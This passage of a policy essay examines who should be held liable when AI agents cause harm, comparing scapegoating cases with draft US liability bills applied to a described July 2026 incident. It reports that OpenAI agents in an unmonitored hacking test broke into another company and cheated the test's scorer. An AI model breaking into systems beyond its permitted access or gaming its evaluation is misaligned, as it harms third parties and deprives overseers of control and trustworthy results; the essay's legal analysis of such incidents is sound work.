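Joe Sullivan's case is the clearest example of a senior person who was at fault. He was Uber's chief security officer in November 2016, when hackers told the company that they had copied the data of about 57 million passengers and drivers. The Federal Trade Commission was already investigating Uber over an earlier breach, and Sullivan had testified to it under oath about the company's security ten days before. His team paid the hackers $100,000 through a programme that rewards people for reporting security flaws, and had them sign agreements falsely stating that they had taken no data. Uber did not tell the commission until a new chief executive disclosed the breach a year later.

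In October 2022 a jury convicted Sullivan of obstructing the commission's investigation and concealing a felony. He received three years' probation and a $50,000 fine, and an appeals court upheld the conviction in 2025. He knew what had happened, no automated system had misled him, and as a former federal prosecutor he was well placed to understand what an investigation required.

Some security professionals nonetheless saw Sullivan as a scapegoat, because Travis Kalanick, the chief executive at the time, had known about the payment and was never charged. Prosecutors gave immunity to a company lawyer who had worked on the agreements in exchange for his testimony, and they agreed not to prosecute Uber. The critics have a fair complaint about how prosecutors chose their defendant, but it doesn't show that Sullivan was innocent. An overseer who edits the logs after an AI agent breaks into another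 company would be in the same position, however badly her superiors had behaved.

Tim Brown's responsibility is harder to judge. He led security at SolarWinds, whose software many large organisations used to manage their networks. Russian spies inserted malicious code into an update that as many as 18,000 customers installed in 2020. In October 2023 the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) sued the company and Brown, accusing them of misleading investors about its defences. A statement on the company's website described good security practices, but Brown's internal presentations had warned that its critical assets were very vulnerable.

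In July 2024 a judge dismissed most of the claims but let the SEC pursue fraud claims over the website statement. The SEC dropped those remaining claims in November 2025, so no court decided whether Brown had committed fraud. Some of the main evidence against him was the warnings he had written. They hurt him because the company had told the public something more reassuring, and they would have helped him if the two accounts had matched. For security chiefs and people who oversee AI agents, the case is a better reason to keep public statements consistent with internal warnings than to put less in writing.

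### The four questions

The cases differ most on whether the accused could have prevented the harm.

| Accused | Could they have stopped the harm? | Did they have the information? | Did they have the time and resources? | Who gained from the arrangement? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vasquez | Probably, by watching the road | Yes, had she looked | A few seconds, with no colleague and no emergency braking | Uber, which could run more cars |
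| Branch managers | No | No. Fujitsu held the error records | No | The Post Office, which collected the money and protected Horizon's reputation |
| Forkner | Perhaps, by telling the FAA. He could not redesign MCAS | Disputed | Enough to report a concern | Boeing, which kept pilot training cheap |
| Sullivan | Yes, since the harm charged was the concealment | Yes | Yes | Uber, which avoided a scandal for a year |
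| Brown | Unclear | He knew of weaknesses but not of the intrusion | Disputed | SolarWinds, which reassured its customers and investors |

The punishments bear little relation to the first three questions. Branch managers who could not have prevented the harm went to prison, while Sullivan, who had ample opportunity to act differently, got probation. This is partly because the courts believed the managers were thieves, and theft usually carries a heavier sentence than obstruction by a first offender. If a court trusts a machine's records, an innocent person can look like an ordinary criminal, and the court may never ask how much control she had over the machine.

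The last column shows who else investigators should have examined and who had the money for better precautions. It is the same in every row, because the employer or the owner of the system always gained, so it cannot show which of the accused were innocent.

The branch managers were plainly scapegoats, because they were powerless and the people with power escaped blame. Sullivan had some power, even if others escaped blame. Vasquez's case falls between these two, because Uber had removed some of the protections that would have made up for her lapse, but she could still have prevented the crash by doing her job.

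### People hired to take the blame

Some laws have encouraged companies to hire people to take the punishment, although none of the people in these cases took a job for that purpose. Germany's press law of 1874 required every newspaper to print the name of a "responsible editor". If an article was criminal, the courts treated that editor as the offender unless special circumstances ruled it out. The editor had to be legally competent, have full civil rights and live in Germany, but did not need any experience of editing or any power over what the paper printed.

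Newspapers responded by naming a *Sitzredakteur*, or "sitting editor", whose main duty was to sit in prison when the authorities objected to what the paper printed. Prosecutors often pursued socialist papers for insulting the Kaiser, but the papers could keep publishing because the people who ran them stayed free. The same arrangement would have worked just as well for a company that wanted to keep running a dangerous machine, though it is easier to sympathise with a newspaper evading censorship.

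A century later, the Australian criminologist John Braithwaite found something similar in the drug industry, where American executives could face the strict liability under which Park was convicted. His *Corporate Crime in the Pharmaceutical Industry* (1984) reported that some companies had what insiders called a "vice-president responsible for going to jail". Executives told him that the company had arranged its lines of responsibility so that this person would take the blame in a crisis. Someone who had served long enough could expect to move sideways to a safer vice-presidency.

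Braithwaite relied on interviews with executives, some of whom may have been exaggerating or joking. The story is still plausible, because a figurehead can be cheaper than a real overseer. A law that required developers to register an overseer for each AI agent, but had regulators check only that person's name and qualifications, would repeat the mistake in the German press law. A company could comply by appointing a well-paid engineer who never delayed a launch.

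A paid scapegoat differs morally from a Post Office branch manager because the scapegoat has agreed to the risk and received something for it. But the effect on public safety may be worse. The Post Office had to keep accusing people who protested their innocence, and some of them eventually exposed the faults in Horizon. A vice-president who expects to be rewarded for loyalty has a strong reason to plead guilty quietly, which could leave a system's faults hidden.

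### Why famous cases mislead

These cases became famous largely because people thought they were unfair, so they cannot show how often scapegoating happens. Suppose prosecutors charge 1,000 people over failures of automated systems, and 50 of the charges are unjust. If journalists write at length about 40 of the unjust cases and 10 of the others, 80% of the famous cases will be unjust, although only 5% of all cases are. Public databases of AI incidents have the same bias, because they draw heavily on news reports.

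Collections of cases can also understate how often people are wrongly blamed. For years most branch managers believed they were alone, and many paid up without going to court. They won in the High Court only after 555 of them sued together with outside funding. A single overseer who accepted a plea bargain or signed a confidentiality agreement might never appear in such a collection. Measuring the true rate would mean taking every serious failure of a given kind of automated system, including those that led to no charges, and recording who had the power to prevent each one.

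As of early December 2026, prosecutors do not appear to have charged anyone for failing to supervise an AI agent, over the July incident or any other. The civil suits that name Sam Altman concern an executive's decisions about a product, not an overseer's failure to step in. The closest criminal cases involve cars. In one mentioned by NHPR, a Tesla on Autopilot ran a red light in 2019 and killed two people. The driver faced what was believed to be the first felony case against a user of partly automated driving. He pleaded no contest and received probation, and prosecutors did not charge Tesla.

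### Safeguards that would have changed the outcomes

When Uber resumed testing in December 2018, it used protections that would probably have saved Herzberg. It put two people in each car, left Volvo's emergency braking on, and installed a camera that sounded a chime if the driver looked away for several seconds. Vasquez might still have picked up her phone, but the second person, the car or the camera would have responded within seconds. For someone overseeing AI agents, the equivalents are a second person who reads severe alerts and a program that pauses the agents if nobody answers. A company should also have to record who decided to remove such a protection, and why. With that record, prosecutors would have had another person to consider alongside Vasquez, and it would have been harder for them to clear Uber in a letter that gave no reasons.

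If the Post Office had been obliged to hand over Horizon's error records before relying on its figures, the branch managers' lawyers could have shown that false shortfalls were a known problem. An overseer accused on the basis of an agent's logs should get the complete logs, the record of known faults, and enough money to pay an expert to read them. Courts should not presume that the computer was right until she has all three. The system's owner should not decide whom to prosecute, either. An independent prosecutor might have asked why so many people with clean records had apparently started stealing soon after the Post Office installed new software.

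Forkner's case shows why companies should require engineers to report changes in writing to the person who describes the system to regulators. If Boeing had required this whenever its engineers altered MCAS, Forkner would have had either the information he needed or no excuse for lacking it. An AI developer could apply the same rule when engineers give its agents new permissions after that person has submitted her account. The rule would protect honest employees and make it easier to convict dishonest ones.

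If Uber's chief executive had also been required to sign the company's answers to the commission, Kalanick would have had to disclose the breach or put his own name to the concealment. That requirement would have served the public rather than Sullivan, who did not need protecting. It would also have helped Brown, because an executive who has to sign a public statement about security, with the security chief's list of known weaknesses attached, has a strong reason to correct the statement or pay for the repairs.

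A regulator trying to prevent paid scapegoats could ask for evidence that the named person has used her power, such as a launch she delayed or a run she stopped. A company could stage a few harmless delays, though, and a good overseer of a safe system may have had little to stop. The regulator could also interview her without her employer present, and ask what she would do if an agent broke into another company that night and whose permission she would need to switch it off.

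## Draft laws and proposals, tested on one incident

No law requires AI developers to adopt most of these safeguards. The bills that American legislators drafted after the July 2026 incident mainly address the more basic question of who should be liable when an agent hacks somebody without human instruction. The incident is a good case for judging these bills because OpenAI both built and ran the agents, no evidence has emerged that anyone there wanted a break-in, and the company had monitoring programs that it did not run on the test.

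### The AI Agent Accountability Act

Republican Senator Josh Hawley and Democratic Senator Chris Murphy announced the AI Agent Accountability Act on October 1, the day after Hawley chaired a hearing on "rogue" AI. The bill would amend the federal hacking statute, which now requires knowing or intentional access. Developers of AI agents and the operators who deploy them could then face criminal charges and civil suits when the agents hack.

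News reports differ on how much fault the bill requires. Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026) reported that developers would be liable for reckless design and users for reckless deployment. *Senators Press for Liability and Transparency After ‘Rogue AI’ Incident* (Krishnan, 2026) described Hawley as pushing for "strict" liability for developers. A more detailed summary from Taiwan, *美國參議員推AI Agent責任法案 防範惡意自動化攻擊* (葉, 2026), reported that a developer would be liable if it failed to use reasonable safeguards against hacking and knew or should have known that its agent could hack. An operator would be liable if it knew that its agent would "recklessly" cause damage. Since recklessness is normally a human state of mind, this probably means that the operator must be reckless.

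On the Taiwanese account, the bill makes developers liable for negligence but operators only for something worse. A manager at a developer who never considers whether a hacking test can reach the internet is probably negligent, but she isn't reckless, because she is unaware of the risk. If the bill required recklessness instead, she wouldn't be liable, and neither would her company unless someone else there saw the danger.

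The requirement that the developer knew or should have known what its agent could do would hardly limit liability. OpenAI had set its models hacking problems, so it knew they could hack, and any developer of an advanced coding model should know the same by now. The case would depend on whether the safeguards were reasonable. Slabe notes that OpenAI ran the test with reduced safeguards, but a developer has to do something like this to find out how well a model can hack. A court would do better to ask whether OpenAI made up for this with other protections, such as a sealed network and live monitoring.

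*Trump’s AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear* (Stanciuc, 2026) instead describes the developer's duty as putting reasonable limits on a model's hacking skills. That rule would be more awkward, because companies use the same skills to find flaws in their own software.

Hawley evidently thinks OpenAI's conduct was bad enough for either version. The IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, quotes a letter in which he described as "reckless" both the test and the company's reported failure to take mitigating measures once it discovered the incident. Prosecutors would still have to prove this, and the best evidence is the warning signs in late May, though only against people who knew of them.

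### Could executives go to jail?

Murphy's press release, which Targeted News Service distributed, had a headline about forcing developers to "Prioritize Safety or Face Prison Time". 葉 also reports that Murphy said executives could go to jail if their products cause damage.

The bill as reported might allow an executive to be convicted, but this is far from certain. The hacking statute applies to "whoever" commits the offence, and federal law generally defines that word to cover individuals as well as companies. An executive who personally decided how to build or run the agents might therefore count as a developer or operator. But the published summaries include nothing like the *Park* rule, which lets courts convict food and drug executives who had the power to prevent a violation and did not use it. If "developer" means only the company, prosecutors would have to prove that an executive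 conspired in the offence or helped to commit it, and both normally require intent.

The same uncertainty affects junior staff. The engineer who launches a test is an "operator" in the everyday sense, and may fit the word better than the chief executive, whom Murphy presumably has in mind. A definition that limited personal liability to people with authority over safeguards would better fit the senators' stated aim and would be simple to write.

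The bill would also let state attorneys general bring cases, according to 葉. That could matter a lot if the Justice Department keeps closing corporate prosecutions. Some states are already interested. Slabe reports that Alabama subpoenaed OpenAI under consumer protection law on August 24, after 15 states had demanded records and tighter controls.

The July incident is an easy case in one respect, because OpenAI was both the developer and the operator. Axios raises the harder case of a business that builds an agent on an open model, runs it on a cloud provider's servers and harms another company. The model's developer may be unable to switch the agent off or see what it is doing. The business can do both, but it may know little about how the model behaves. On 葉's account, the developer would answer for carelessness and the business only for recklessness. That seems the wrong way round for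 open models, since the business has more control.

### Strict liability for developers

Representative Lori Trahan, a Democrat from Massachusetts, released a draft of the CLAIM Act in early October. According to Stanciuc, the bill would hold developers responsible for harm even if they had taken reasonable care. Wu (2026) reports in *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* that it would make it easier for third parties to sue developers. Hugging Face is clearly a third party, since it had not agreed to OpenAI's test or heard of it.

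Strict liability makes more lawsuits worth bringing. Suppose a break-in costs a small company $2 million. Proving carelessness would cost it $1.2 million in legal and expert fees, and it has an even chance of winning. It would lose an average of $200,000 by suing, so it won't sue. If it has to prove only that the developer's agents caused the damage, its costs might fall to $300,000 and its chance of winning might rise to 90%. It would then gain an average of $1.5 million by suing.

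Slabe discusses law professor Gabriel Weil's comparison of AI development with keeping wild animals. Weil has argued for strict liability for years, and his version also deals with disasters too large for any company to pay for. Courts would add punitive damages when a smaller incident came close to such a disaster. If one in every 1,000 break-ins of a certain kind would turn into a $100 billion catastrophe, the developer should pay an extra $100 million for each of the others. Nobody knows the ratio, but a court that leaves the catastrophe out of the damages is in effect assuming that the risk is zero.

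Individuals are not liable under this scheme, and they don't need to be. The developer can pay far more than any employee, and it chooses how much to spend on safeguards. Because the victim does not have to prove fault, nobody has to establish which employee knew what. An individual under the same rule could take every precaution and still lose everything she owned.

Other proposals differ mostly in what the victim must prove and how far the developer can pass on the bill:

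- **Paul Ohm's recommendations.** The Georgetown law professor proposed strict liability for serious physical injury or death, as LaCasse, in *US Senate subcommittee tackles rogue AI risks, accountability*, reports. That would not have covered July, when nobody was hurt. Ohm would also let victims of an AI agent's cyberattack sue the developer and deployer under the hacking statute. Victims can already sue under that statute, but only over conduct that violates it, which requires a guilty human.
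- **The AI LEAD Act.** A summary from the Senate Judiciary Committee explains that this bill would apply product liability to AI systems. Victims, state attorneys general and the federal government could sue a developer over a defective design or a failure to warn, among other grounds.
- **Senator Marsha Blackburn's draft.** It would allow negligence, strict liability and warranty claims against developers, according to the law firm Barnes & Thornburg, but would also override states' own frameworks for regulating AI.
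- **A model bill for legislators.** The Future of Life Institute (2026), which campaigns on the risks of advanced AI, would make developers of the most advanced models strictly liable and give victims six years from discovering an injury to sue. It would also void contracts that make others indemnify the developer. Without a rule like that, a developer could use its terms of service to pass the cost on to its customers, including the Australian whose agent allegedly hacked a fitness-class booking system.

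All of these depend on a victim or a public official who is willing to sue, and Hugging Face was not. Strict liability would have improved its bargaining position, but it might still have preferred a partnership with OpenAI.

### An offence of failing to prevent harm

Slabe's proposed crime could be prosecuted whether or not the victim was willing to sue. It adapts a British offence from 2023, under which a large organisation is guilty if someone associated with it commits fraud to benefit the organisation. The organisation escapes conviction only by proving that it had reasonable procedures to prevent fraud.

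For AI, Slabe would drop the requirement of an underlying crime, because a machine's conduct does not fit offences written for people. The prosecution would have to prove that an AI system caused harm above a threshold set by statute, and that the defendant company both developed and deployed the system. Deployment would include internal use, so a test like OpenAI's would count. The company could defend itself by proving, on the balance of probabilities, that it took reasonable precautions and exercised due diligence. Slabe describes this as in substance a negligence offence with the burden of proof reversed.

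Britain abandoned a similar reversal of the burden of proof for senior bankers, but it is easier to justify for a company, which can't go to prison and holds nearly all the evidence about its own safeguards. OpenAI would have had to explain in open court why it did not run its monitoring programs on the test, and prove that this was reasonable. Gaps in the public record would then count against it, whereas in an ordinary prosecution they would help it.

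Slabe expects few convictions and thinks the main benefit would be to change how companies behave. Besides fining a convicted developer, a court could order it to withdraw a model or put it on probation with a supervised compliance programme. American law has a rough precedent in the crime of failing to maintain an anti-money-laundering programme, to which TD Bank pleaded guilty in 2024. That crime requires wilfulness, so Slabe's proposed offence would go considerably further.

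The offence applies only to a company that both develops and deploys the system, which leaves a gap. A hospital that bought an agent and gave it far too much access could not be guilty, because it did not develop the agent. The developer could be guilty, because releasing a system to the public counts as deployment, and it would have to show that its precautions covered what the hospital did. Legislators could close the gap by applying the offence separately to each company, with precautions suited to its role.

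### Treating the agent's acts as the company's

Mihailis Diamantis would change less of the law. If a company controls an AI system and benefits from what the system does, courts would treat the system's conduct as the company's own, much as they treat an employee's. Existing criminal laws would then apply to companies without a new statute for each kind of harm.

Slabe objects that this would make a company that took precautions as guilty as a careless one. The second objection is that most crimes require a state of mind, which Diamantis would infer from patterns of harmful conduct, and such a pattern may be difficult and expensive to prove. The Institute for Law & AI's *Why Give AI Agents Actual Legal Duties?* identifies a related problem in civil law. An employer is liable for an employee's conduct only if that conduct was legally wrong, and an AI agent with no legal duties cannot breach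 any. The institute proposes giving AI agents duties of their own.

Another difficulty in the July incident is whether OpenAI benefited. It ran the test to learn how capable its models were, and agents that cheat the scorer make the results useless. A prosecutor could reply that OpenAI benefited from the test as a whole, just as a delivery company benefits from a driver's round even if the driver hits a cyclist. American courts have often accepted this kind of argument about human employees. The pattern of conduct would be easier to show than Slabe suggests, at least in this case, because about 700 agents took part and left written reasoning.

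### A "responsible person" for each AI

In their 2019 article *Punishing Artificial Intelligence*, the law professors Ryan Abbott and Alex Sarch considered whether the law should convict AI systems themselves, but preferred more modest changes to the laws that apply to people. They suggested, among other things, designating a "responsible person" for an AI, with default rules for identifying one if nobody had been designated. That person would have statutory duties and could face criminal penalties for neglecting them.

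This design settles most clearly in advance who will answer for a harm, but it is also the easiest to abuse. A developer could designate a figurehead, like the German newspapers' sitting editors, with no power to stop a launch. Whether the design works depends on what the duties are and whether the person has the authority to perform them. Nobody could be sure of fulfilling a duty to "prevent the agent from causing harm", but a designated person could confirm before each test that the network is sealed and the monitoring is on, and refuse to let the test start otherwise.

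The responsible person need not be human. If a company can fill the role, the requirement to name one has much the same effect as company liability plus a registration requirement. If only a human can, as with the technical supervisor of a German driverless vehicle, the legislature should also make the company liable. Otherwise the company will have little reason to choose someone who would oppose its decisions.

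### Whether existing law is enough

The White House would rather rely on lawsuits than write new rules. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told Congress in September that the best guarantee of safety is that "the creators are liable for what they build and generate", as Stanciuc recounts. David Sacks, the administration's former AI adviser, also argues that existing liability laws work better than new rules.

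This view has some merit. Courts have adapted negligence and product liability to cars, medicines and software, and Ohm told the Senate hearing that the flexibility of this old case law is its "genius". The LASST suit against OpenAI may lead at least one court to examine the July incident without new legislation.

But Bessent's sentence describes a rule that American law doesn't have. Creators are liable for what they build only if the victim proves carelessness or a defect, or persuades a court to extend strict liability to AI. Taken literally, the sentence is a better argument for the CLAIM Act than for leaving the law alone. The gap in criminal law is larger. In remarks to Bloomberg that Stanciuc quotes, Weil warned that an agent might do what a person would be prosecuted for, "and yet no one could be liable under current law".

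An executive order from June 2026 told the Justice Department to prioritise cases against people who use AI agents for nefarious purposes (Baker McKenzie, 2026). That would cover a criminal who uses an agent to attack a bank, but not an engineer whose agent escapes during a test. For accidents, the White House has relied on promises and warnings. On September 29, AI executives signed a set of safety commitments that President Trump called "morally binding", and on October 9 the White House's new Super Intelligence Force told companies to report incidents and repair any harm.

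### Whether to leave individuals out

*How to Count AIs*, by Arbel and colleagues, contains an argument against relying on human liability at all. If an agent makes thousands of decisions that nobody reviews, threatening its owner or overseer with liability may be unfair, because she could not have prevented the harm, and ineffective, because the threat does not change what the agent does. The argument is convincing for a customer or a monitor with 200,000 actions to check. It is much weaker for an executive who decides how many monitors to hire or whether a test can reach the internet, because fear of liability can change those decisions and, through them, what the agent does.

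Company liability can also affect individuals. Slabe points out that a corporate conviction affects "the officers whose careers and reputations are on the line". After a company pays a large judgment, its board may well dismiss the executive responsible, though it could instead dismiss a junior employee and present that as accountability.

Tsetis makes the best-known reply, that fines are "just another line item" for a rich company while its leaders stand to make billions and personally risk nothing. He adds that an executive who misstates revenue to investors can be personally liable, but one whose decisions contribute to a large cyberattack is not. Tsetis has invested in Anthropic and xAI, two of OpenAI's competitors, so the rule he wants would also apply to people he has backed. He bases his claim that such a rule works on his experience running a supplement company.

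The arithmetic supports him in some cases. A company with $20 billion in annual revenue takes in more than $50 million a day, so one day's sales could cover a $50 million fine. Treating a fine as a line item, as an economist would favor, works only if the company ends up paying for all the harm it does. It doesn't work for conduct that should not be allowed at any price, such as hiding an intrusion from the victim, and the case for punishing a person is strongest there.

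Legislators could combine the two approaches, for example by making the company liable under an offence like Slabe's and allowing a separate charge against any executive who knowingly approved going without the safeguard. Britain's Automated Vehicles Act already has a similar structure for false safety information. Australian workplace manslaughter offences also cover officers, but an equivalent for AI agents would not have applied to the July incident because nobody died. A recent change in English law makes it easier to convict a company of a crime, but only if a senior manager committed it.

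### The designs applied to July 2026

The table assumes that each design had been law in July and that courts would interpret it as its supporters describe.

| Design | OpenAI | Senior executive | Test's designer | Monitor on duty | Fact that would decide it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Existing law | Civil claims possible; a hacking charge unlikely | Unlikely | Unlikely | Unlikely | Whether anyone intended or knew of the intrusion. No evidence of this has emerged |
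| AI Agent Accountability Act | Probably | Unclear | Possibly, as an operator | Unlikely | Why the monitoring was off, and who understood the warnings in May |
| Strict liability (CLAIM Act draft, Weil) | Yes, if someone sues | No | No | No | How much harm the agents caused. Hugging Face's total loss is not public |
| Slabe's offence | Yes, unless it proves reasonable precautions | No | No | No | Whether the harm passed the threshold, and whether running the test unmonitored was reasonable |
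| Diamantis's rule | Perhaps | No | No | No | Whether OpenAI benefited, and what state of mind a court would infer |
| Abbott and Sarch's "responsible person" | Possibly, by default | If designated and negligent | If designated and negligent | If designated and negligent | Whom OpenAI would have designated, and with what duties |

OpenAI is the most likely defendant under almost every proposal. Whether any individual would be liable depends on facts the company has not made public. It has not identified who decided which tests its monitoring programs would cover, or who set up the network that the agents got through. It is also unclear whether anyone asked for monitoring and was refused, and whether those who noticed the message board in May had any power over the July test.

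Suppose internal emails showed that the test's designer asked for monitoring in June and an executive refused in order to save two days. Under the Hawley-Murphy bill, the designer would have a good defence. The executive would be at serious risk of being held liable, provided that "developer" or "operator" covers her and she understood the risk. Under Slabe's offence, OpenAI's claim to have taken reasonable precautions would fail, but the executive would face no charge. Under strict liability, the emails would not affect who pays for the damage. They would matter only to a claim for extra damages and to OpenAI's board.

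Suppose instead that nobody had thought about monitoring, because the programs covered other activities and no one's job included asking about this one. Many people would each have made a small omission. Strict liability handles this well, and so does Slabe's offence, which judges the company's precautions as a whole. The Hawley-Murphy bill could still cover the company if it requires only negligence, but a recklessness standard would let everyone off. The best reason to have a "responsible person" may be that asking about monitoring would have been their job.

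Most of these designs do not make the monitor liable, so she fares better than the research on blame would suggest. She could still lose her job, or be the obvious choice when a company needs to name a "responsible person" on the form.

### Prospects in Congress

None of these designs is law in the United States. Reports conflict on whether Hawley and Murphy have formally introduced their bill. Graham (2026) wrote in *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say* on October 1 that they had, while LaCasse wrote the next day that they had announced plans to. Trahan released her CLAIM Act as a draft. The AI LEAD Act is a formal bill, but Dick Durbin, who sponsored it with Hawley, is retiring from the Senate. Senator Mark Warner's similarly named AI AGENT Act is a separate bill, which he introduced on July 21 according to Davis Wright Tremaine (2026).

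Congress is open in principle to criminal penalties for AI companies. In April the Senate Judiciary Committee unanimously approved the GUARD Act, which would impose them on companies whose chatbots engage in sexual conduct with minors or urge them to harm themselves (Senator Hawley's office, *Senator Hawley's GUARD Act to Protect Kids from AI Chatbots Passes Committee*, 2026). But it is easier to win support for protecting children from chatbots than for liability over failed security tests. At Hawley's September hearing, most of the other Republicans put more emphasis on staying ahead of China.

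Democrats won both houses of Congress by wide margins in November and take control in January 2027. Any bill that has not passed by then expires and must be reintroduced. Hawley will lose the subcommittee chair he used to promote his bill, but Murphy will be in the majority. The law firm WilmerHale expects AI to top the new Congress's agenda. The news site Transformer judged that strong AI legislation had become much more likely, though it would still need President Trump's signature.

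Trump might be more likely to sign a liability bill than a bill creating a new regulator, because his own officials recommend liability as the alternative to regulation. They might still object to strict liability, or to prison for executives who visit the White House. *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe* (Rozen, 2026) reported that Senate negotiators were discussing a narrower option in September, which would make AI companies demonstrate that they are taking reasonable precautions. This legislation would complement the Hawley-Murphy bill, because juries deciding whether safeguards were reasonable would then have something to compare them with.
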